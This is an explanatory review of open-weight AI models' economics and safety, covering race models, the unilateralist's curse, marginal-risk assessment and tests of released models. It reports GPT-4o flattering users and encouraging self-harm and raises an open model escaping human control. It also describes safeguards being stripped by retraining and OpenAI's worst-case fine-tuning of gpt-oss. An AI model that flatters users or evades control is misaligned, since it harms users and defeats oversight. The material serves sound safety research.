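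The second step treats a higher benchmark score as a better product. Nagle and Yue don't assume that customers are making a mistake, and they present the $24.8 billion as a measure of how much everything else must matter to them. Some of the omitted reasons are sound:

- A team may have spent months writing instructions that suit one model, and would have to rewrite and retest them.
- A large supplier accepts legal responsibility in its contracts, which a small hosting company may not.
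- Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as how often a model makes things up.
- Some customers worry about the security of a foreign model or an unfamiliar host.

Other reasons are closer to mistakes. Customers may not know that a better model has come out, or may believe that using an open model exposes their data to the public. Nagle and Yue cannot tell how much each reason contributes. Better information would fix misunderstandings, but customers with good reasons to stay would lose something of value by switching, so the true benefit of switching could be much smaller than the saving on the bill.

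The calculation also holds prices fixed. If most of the market tried to switch from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, OpenAI would probably cut its price and the hosts would run short of chips, as Moonshot did after it unveiled Kimi K3. Customers could also have made some of the saving without open models, by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

Nagle and Yue also estimated the opposite case, in which open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. Those users would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market, or 1.0 to 3.5% of total spending. The estimate assumes that closed companies would not have raised their prices without free competitors, and it leaves out the value of adapting a model or learning from it.

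*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) compares today's caution about open models to the 1990s, when companies hesitated to adopt Linux and later changed their minds. Nagle wrote this summary for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and where he is advising chief economist. The growth of open models on OpenRouter in 2026 fits the comparison with Linux, at least for customers who find it easy to switch. But open models also improved a great deal during that time, so the growth does not show that customers were choosing badly in 2025.

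Companies' own accounts of switching also need careful reading. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives the example of Stripe, a payments company that cut the cost of running its models by 73% after moving to open ones. Stripe now needs a third as many chips. A company that buys closed models has no chips of its own to cut, so part of the saving must have come from running models more efficiently.

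### What developers and companies report

In a survey of 1,494 developers that Mozilla commissioned from the research firm SlashData in May 2026, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But among 954 professional developers, more had put a closed model into production (63%) than an open one (51%).

Larger companies were much more likely than small ones to have closed models in production (73% compared with 54%), but only slightly more likely to have open ones (57% compared with 53%), according to Carey. Mozilla attributes this to a lack of tools and support rather than to the models themselves. The developers' answers mostly support that explanation. When asked about problems with open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, 24% maintenance, and only 17% poor performance. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but these answers don't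 present it favorably. They also fit the theory that complementary assets, such as support and computing power, protect large suppliers.

Figures for open models are much higher in surveys of companies than in spending data. Linux Foundation research funded by Meta found that 63% of companies use open-source AI. PyTorch's *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (2025) reports that 89% of organisations that use AI have some open-source AI in their systems. Two-thirds of organisations said open-source AI was cheaper to deploy. The 89% figure is compatible with Menlo's finding that open models have 11% of enterprise spending, because it counts any company that runs one small open model, even if the company buys everything else from Anthropic.

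### Whether openness brings in new firms

To study how openness affects the entry of new developers, researchers need a sudden change in openness and a way to estimate what would have happened without it. The closest case is PyTorch, free software that most AI developers use to build and train models. Meta created PyTorch and later handed it over to the Linux Foundation. Nagle and Yue found that other companies, especially chip manufacturers, contributed noticeably more after the transfer.

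The transfer changed who controlled PyTorch, which was already free to use and modify. Companies seem more willing to improve a shared tool when a competitor doesn't own it. Chip makers had a particular reason to contribute, because a chip that runs PyTorch well is easier to sell. They were established businesses, so the result is evidence that existing companies did more work, not that new ones entered.

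The lesson applies only partly to model weights. An engineer at a chip company can write faster code for PyTorch, and everyone who installs the next version gets it. There is no equally reliable way to merge an improvement into Llama, because its next version depends on a training run that Meta designs and pays for. Handing Llama's existing weights to a foundation would reassure companies that build on them, but the foundation would still need chips and money to train a successor.

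Nagle, Nataliya Langburd Wright and Shane Greenstein found that when a country's contributions to open-source software rise, so does its number of start-ups, as the PyTorch article describes. Start-ups that contribute more also tend to grow faster. Having more good programmers could explain both results, since they contribute to open-source software and also help start and grow companies. Even if openness causes some of the growth, the effect may not carry over to open-weight models, because writing shared software teaches skills that downloading a model does not. A new software company can also run its product on cheap machines, whereas a new model maker still has to pay for pretraining.

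Investors fund companies built on open-source software. *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro, 2025), which the Linux Foundation produced with an investment firm and a trade group for such companies, counts an average of $9 billion a year across about 250 deals. But the report's list of large investments in 2024 includes $11 billion for xAI, which Nagle and Yue place among the companies that focus almost entirely on closed models. The report is therefore weak evidence of how much money open weights attract.

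Menlo's survey has better evidence on application builders. Start-ups earned 63% of the revenue from AI applications sold to businesses in 2025, up from 36% the year before. The coding tool Cursor overtook GitHub Copilot among many developers partly because it adopted Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out, though Cursor has also built its own model on Qwen. New companies were entering this market while open models' share of enterprise spending was falling. Open weights may have helped some of these companies, but most application builders evidently did not need open weights.

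### How investors reacted to open releases

Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors expect a release to hurt. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares R1's release with Kimi K3's. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5% both times, but different shares fell the most.

| Company | After DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | After Kimi K3, July 2026 |
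|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model very cheaply, which made investors doubt future demand for chips. Moonshot made no such claim and charged nearly as much as its American rivals. Moonshot's Kimi K3 most obviously hurt other Chinese companies that train open models. Z.ai, which had made the best open model until then, had few other businesses, whereas Alibaba has a cloud service and an online shop. Contracts that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively.

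This supports the theoretical prediction that a free model hurts other model makers, and suggests that it most hurts those with similar models. The evidence is thin, though. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Moonshot had also promised the weights but not yet released them, so investors may have been reacting to a strong new competitor, regardless of whether its model was open.

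Björkegren studied many more releases and a different market, American government bonds. The sample was 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Björkegren measured how bond yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. Long-term yields tend to rise when investors expect faster growth, more borrowing or higher inflation.

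Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. If releases had no effect, chance would produce a fall that large at most 1% of the time and a rise that large 4 to 8% of the time. The most reliable result is the difference between the two groups, which was 0.27 to 0.30 points. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

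No single release accounts for the pattern. The models' performance does not explain it either, nor does whether a Chinese company made them, among open models. The evidence for the rise around open releases is weaker than the evidence for the fall around closed ones. In the releases from 2023 and 2024 alone, the rise is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The study's 47 event windows also overlap. At 31 days each, they total 1,457 days in a period with only about 700 trading days, so a typical day falls in two windows. Björkegren separates the effects of different releases by assuming that they add up. The results also depend on companies not timing their open and closed releases around different economic news.

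Even if the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. Björkegren suggests that open models let a wider range of firms invest in AI, which would increase borrowing and push yields up. That would be evidence of entry, or at least of investors expecting it. But yields could also rise if investors expected open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. Share prices do little to separate these explanations. American technology shares did somewhat worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, as they would if investors expected more competition, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

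## What race models say about more competitors and safety

A company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to cut its safety testing short. Economists and philosophers have studied this pressure with mathematical models, and in most of them more competitors make a disaster more likely. But the competitors in these models are teams that might finish first, and releasing an AI model's weights creates few such teams. It can still affect a race in other ways, such as by helping trailing teams catch up.

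### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

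A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

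*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so its safety is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The capabilities of *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1), and the leader's lead is one of those gaps. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so safety averages 1/(*n* + 1) and the risk of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1), or two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. This result matches Armstrong and colleagues' general formula.

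These risks are so high partly because a team that abandons safety can make up for even the largest possible gap in capability. Armstrong and colleagues let capability range from 0 to a number *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety, and the race is safer.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The table shows the results of their formulas for a dangerous race (*e* = 1, *μ* = 1) and a milder one (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5).

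| Race | Teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if they know only their own | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Dangerous | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Milder | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Milder | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

Extra teams make the milder race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, because strong ones expect to win anyway. A team cuts safety if its capability is below 1.5 out of 5 in a two-team race, or below 3 in a five-team race. But the chance that all five teams fall below 3 is only 8%, compared with a 9% chance that both teams in a two-team race fall below 1.5. When all the teams are that weak, the best of five also cuts safety less, on average, than the better of two.

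Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. This would count against open weights, since rivals can test a released model as much as they like. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can adjust their speed as the race goes on. The leading firm races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that hidden capabilities make this arrangement harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's capability can therefore lead a team to cut corners in a single contest, but help firms cooperate when they can respond to each other.

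### Whether later models agree

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by their university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

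In a market below the critical size, giving each firm more resources makes a disaster less likely, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above that size, extra resources make a disaster more likely. Free models reduce what closed companies can earn, as in Taylor's investment model, so they could make a small industry more dangerous and a crowded one safer.

In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. When another lab joins, each lab has one more rival to take the prize from. Each lab's own speed also accounts for a smaller part of the total danger, so it has less reason to slow down. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

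The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and used to set up the three-lab case. The result is the comparison between different numbers of labs. It also assumes that adding labs does not by itself add danger if all labs work at the same pace. If each new lab does add danger of its own, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

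Mattias Polborn, who worked on the model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, had earlier reached a different result alone. In his *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes everyone less reckless. If this is right, breaking a monopoly is dangerous, but a third or fourth competitor would help. The two papers differ in what the players choose: a level of risky activity in the first, and how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety in the second. The effect of additional competitors evidently depends on details that are hard to observe in real companies.

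*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market without a race, in which a company provides an AI model and other firms use it. In this analysis, open-weight models give those firms an alternative but do not change how much the companies invest in safety. This result assumes that the open-weight model behaves like the provider's own.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They took the opponent's earlier choices into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A release that helps weaker developers catch up might therefore make them more careful, even as it puts more pressure on the leader. But people playing a simplified game may behave differently from companies with billions of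 dollars at stake.

### What openness does to a race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a release can increase the risk without adding teams if all the teams learn from it, because their capabilities move closer together. With two teams, halving the range of capabilities in the dangerous race raises the risk from 67% to 83%, as much as adding three teams would.

Openness can also reduce enmity, because losing is less bad if the winner will share its technology. When teams know everyone's capability, halving enmity in the dangerous race lowers the risk from 67% to 42% with two teams and from 83% to 67% with five, so five teams that expect to share the benefits are about as safe as two that do not.

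Both effects appear in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early analysis of the question. Bostrom wrote mainly about companies that publish their source code and research ideas promptly, since few people were then debating the release of weights. In the short term, he expected openness to spread existing techniques faster and do more good than harm. In the long term, he expected developers with the same algorithms to differ mainly in their computing power and data, which would make the race to build superintelligent AI closer.

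A developer in a close race can fall behind if it pauses. Suppose developers can do some necessary safety work only after the rest of a system is finished, and the work takes six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do it and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would lose it. The same problem arises if safeguards make a system much slower. A larger group of closely matched developers is also harder to coordinate and more likely to include one that will go ahead without the safeguards.

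Bostrom also gives reasons to favour openness. Outsiders can help with safety, where their help may be especially valuable because developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. A close race also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But Bostrom tentatively concludes that making the race closer would increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Sharing safety techniques, by contrast, seems clearly good.

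Timing complicates this conclusion. A company could publish freely while AI is weak and stop when AI becomes dangerous, and its early publications would have made little difference by then. But a company that can stop whenever it likes, as Meta did for a time with Muse Spark, has not made a credible promise to share.

The pressure Bostrom feared already exists among the leading companies, which keep their best weights private. If Anthropic stopped for six months, it would probably lose its position to OpenAI or Google even if nobody released any weights.

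Complete openness could have the opposite effect from partial openness. In Gan's model, if all labs publish their capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead and none has a reason to race. Each lab's research also speeds up every other lab, so each one takes the full danger of faster progress into account. As a result, the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the three-lab example, the last stage of development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

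Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. If the delay were short, labs would still have some reason to race, but less. On Gan's numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, and a three-month head start by about 1.25. But all the labs would have to take part, and the leading ones keep their findings and best weights private. An open-weight model from a trailing company does little to remove the leaders' reasons to race.

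### Which competitors choose to release

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the choice between openness and secrecy as a game. Each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. Opening a model brings help from outside developers, a better reputation and easier recruitment, but it also helps competitors. A developer therefore opens its model if doing so helps it more than it helps its best rival.

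For illustration, suppose three developers have progress scores of 100, 95 and 60.

- If the weakest opens its model, it gains 5 and each rival learns enough to gain 2. Its deficit to the leader shrinks from 40 to 37, so it should open.
- If the leader opens its model, it also gains 5, but the second developer gains 8. Its lead shrinks from 5 to 2, so it should stay closed.

The leader would not mind if its release also raised the weakest developer's score by 30, to 90, because the second developer's score would still be higher. Only the strongest rival matters to the leader, and a release can change which developer that is.

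If all developers start out closed, those furthest behind therefore usually have the most reason to open their models. This fits the history of the Chinese labs that used releases to attract attention and users. It also suggests that a typical release barely changes the gap between the leaders, who have less to learn from a weaker model. It mainly helps other developers who are behind.

Mladenovic and colleagues also allow for partial openness, such as publishing weights but not training data. In that case, there is always a stable outcome, in which no developer wants to change its choice. If developers can only be fully open or fully closed, it can be very hard to determine whether there is a stable outcome in which any of them is open, although a computer can do this for a handful of developers.

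The game has a fixed number of players, so it cannot show whether releases attract new ones. Because it also leaves out safety, two outcomes with equal scientific progress count as equally good even if one is far more dangerous.

### When one actor is enough

Some harms require only one person or organisation to act. If *n* actors each have an independent probability *p* of taking a harmful step, the probability that at least one does is

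1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6% for 10 actors and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this can happen even when everyone means well. Each actor estimates whether an action would do good, and the most optimistic one may go ahead even when the actors are right on average that it would do harm. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it.

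In the main example, the action's harm is as large as the typical error in the actors' estimates. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one, and with four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The formula assumes that actors make mistakes independently, but developers read much of the same research and often follow the same laws. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a widely shared mistake. If it occurs, each actor has a 10% chance of taking the harmful step, and otherwise nobody does. Each actor's overall probability is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of them takes the step can't exceed 10%, however many actors there are.

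| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts, independent mistakes | Chance that someone acts, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 10% |

The independence assumption matters a great deal when there are many actors. It is more reasonable for people scattered around the world with different motives than for a dozen companies that watch one another closely. Imitation is common, since one company's release can encourage others, but imitation affects how many act rather than whether anyone goes first.

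Well-meaning actors can also correct for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint is evidence that the action is harmful. In its example, 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgement, the chance that someone takes a harmful action is 99%. If they take into account what the others' restraint would imply, each person who favours acting acts only about 15% of the time, and the chance falls to about 43%. But a beneficial action then has an 18% chance of not happening.

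A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues likewise recommend that people discuss the decision with others who could act, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Rival companies may do neither, because they have commercial reasons to release a model whatever they believe about the common good. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, rejects the presumption against acting alone. By the same arithmetic, somebody is likely to take a useful step that others wrongly oppose.

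For open-weight models, the right value of *n* depends on whether the harmful step is releasing the model or misusing it. Only an organisation that has a dangerous model can release it. If each of the roughly seventeen developers that had trained models near the frontier by mid-2025 had a 1% chance of making a harmful release, the chance of at least one would be 16%. After a release, anyone who downloads the weights can try to misuse them. If 100,000 people have the weights and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing serious harm, the chance that someone does is 63%. A single company can therefore increase the number of actors even if no new company joins the race.

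Keeping a model private may only postpone the harm if someone else will soon release a similar one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore measures the benefit of withholding weights by how long it delays each kind of actor. A government that can train its own model may lose little time, while a small group without chips may have to wait for the next release.

### Who counts as a competitor

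In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows every team's capability chooses its level of safety based on its lead over the second team, so a developer that is always far behind does not affect that choice. Extra teams increase the risk in the model because each newcomer is as likely as any existing team to finish first. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen for legal work has no such chance and should not be counted in *n*, the number of teams.

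In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that in 2016 he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open. He and other critics did not know how much would depend on computing and training. They expected powerful AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, in which case anyone with an open model could have become a frontier lab. Alexander finds today's situation less frightening because people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it".

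Alexander is right about the next frontier model, but the claim is slightly too strong because people often improve released models for particular purposes. Few organisations can make a frontier model, but more could if training became much cheaper or if a downloaded model could do much of the research, though its owner would still need chips for the experiments.

Alexander also thinks closed models' lead, about six months by the essay's estimate, limits the danger of an open model escaping human control. If companies had already learned to control their own models, those models could help people prepare before an equally capable open one appeared. The more recent estimates of three to four months would leave less time.

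Developers who don't train frontier models can still influence the race indirectly. Application builders who switch to free models reduce the leaders' revenue, and a company that is losing customers may release its next model sooner. Race models usually leave this out because the teams in them compete for a single large prize. Customers who adapt or use open models are better understood as part of the leaders' market than as additional teams.

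### The case against having few developers

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety. But they count any outcome without a disaster as a success for the winner, however it uses its power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few decide the values of AGI. Alexander similarly writes that open weights could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

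Whether a monopoly is safer than a race depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a sole developer has a 20% chance of abusing its power, that the abuse would be as bad as a disaster caused by racing, and that two rivals would prevent each other from doing the same. If both rivals know each other's capability, the risk from racing is 67% in the dangerous race described earlier and 10% in the milder one. A monopoly would therefore be safer than the dangerous race but not the milder one, and nobody knows which race is closer to reality.

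Opening a model also does not necessarily spread power evenly. When everyone has the same algorithms, influence tends to go to whoever has the most computing power. Bostrom points out that this favours existing governments and wealthy institutions, and that some people may prefer them to have influence rather than a single lab that happens to make a breakthrough. Access still matters to people in poorer regions, even if it brings them little influence. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities there could miss out on the benefits of AI.

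Another objection to having few developers is that each becomes a single point of failure. Customers of a closed model are in trouble if its owner goes bankrupt, has a long outage or changes its terms. Customers of a popular open model can move to another host or run the weights themselves, which protects them from the failure of a company but not from a flaw in the model.

Thousands of models adapted from the same base model may share its flaws. For example, a weakness that arose when Alibaba pretrained a Qwen base model could remain in many of the models adapted from it. Bostrom anticipated that openness might produce more AI systems but also make them more alike. Several developers who each pretrain their own models offer better protection against a shared flaw, but they are also the ones most likely to race.

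Bostrom also doubts that a balance of power among many AI systems would protect people. The systems might interact in unexpected ways, and possibly none of them would act in human interests. If some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against, its use would also be harder to prevent in a world with many independent actors.

The effect of a new competitor depends partly on what it is trying to achieve, so a government could add a developer without adding to the pressure to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful.

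## Tests and incidents involving the safety of released models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and note that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could ask Hugging Face to delete the files, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it.

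### What a developer gives up

By default, the developer also cannot see how people use the model, wherever it runs (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). A hosting company can agree to monitor for misuse, but this does not cover copies run on private computers.

A developer can publish a repaired version of a flawed model but can't make anyone install it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) adds that people exploiting the flaw have a strong reason to keep the old version.

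Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others come from training, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. They conclude that no safeguard survives enough retraining, so the most a developer can do is make the retraining expensive.

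Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users who fine-tuned a model for other purposes damaged its safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. Developers who adapt a model therefore can't rely on the original safety tests.

Closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Users trick them into answering questions they are meant to refuse, and customers who pay to fine-tune them can weaken their safeguards. But the owner can close an account, repair the fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

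### The marginal-risk framework

A dangerous-sounding ability matters less if people already have it by other means. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose measuring marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. Their framework has six steps. One of their examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software, which they assessed in February 2024:

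1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here, attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments use a model to search software for flaws they can exploit.
2. Ask how large the risk would be without open-weight models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Companies scan their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.
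4. Look for evidence that open-weight models make things worse. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used one to automate the search. They also doubted that the owner of a closed model could reliably spot such misuse, because defenders make the same requests.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
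6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep having better tools, will invest in using them, and will not lose ground as models improve.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" used the same steps to assess two risks of open models. It concluded that the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but much higher for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone, and several cases had already caused clear harm.

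Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete. Those six do not show on their own that open-weight models add risk, though their findings may still be correct. Employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open models, helped write the framework. Requiring a comparison is still reasonable, and the result can count against open models, as the image example shows.

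The low rating for finding software flaws depended on the state of AI in early 2024, and models have become far better at hacking since. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot determine whether a model should be released. They also acknowledge that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The case for alternatives to full release

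Seger and colleagues had made a more cautious argument a few months earlier. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but expected that some future models would be too dangerous to release, "at least not initially". They argued that openness helps defenders more than attackers in ordinary software. With highly capable AI models, they expected the balance to shift towards attackers, partly because faults in these models take longer to find and are harder to repair.

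Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, starting with a small group, and give researchers and auditors special access through its own service. Giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI could spread power without making models downloadable. They also wanted developers to test what a model could do after others modified it, and governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

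Some developers have briefly delayed releasing a model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in 2026 while vetted security partners tested it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, British and American government testers examined the model's hacking ability, as they describe in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These delays allow time for tests, but Seger and colleagues had in mind waiting until society was better able to cope with a model, which could take much longer.

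When Özcan and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025, developers still had no common standard for deciding what to release. They noted that one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another could publish a similar one after little testing. Staged release works best when few developers have models of that quality, or when all of those developers stage their releases. Legal limits remain in dispute.

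The two camps now agree more on research. Seger and several of Kapoor's co-authors later joined Casper in listing 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer, including how to release them in stages.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the results. Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the model refused dangerous requests, which is little help in predicting what happens after someone removes the refusals.

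The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could adapt gpt-oss but could not train a model as good from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

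| Area | Compared with o3 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the strongest open model, but still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | Broke into none of the simulated networks without hints, and neither did o3 |

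OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal safety group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below that level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open model already scored as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, or nearly as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary version.

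This was a much harder test than counting refusals, and few attackers would have OpenAI's training system. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models may be more dangerous than the comparison suggests. They also did not try extensive further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI filtered out. The result also reflects only what OpenAI could do with gpt-oss in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

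Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher on a dangerous skill than the best open model before it. Each release looks like a small step, but together they raise the score by 30 points. With more companies releasing strong models, each can truthfully say that its own release changes little.

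### Removing dangerous material before training

If retraining can undo a refusal, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

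The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining collection. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every flagged document.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the target material and equally well on other subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for as many as 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

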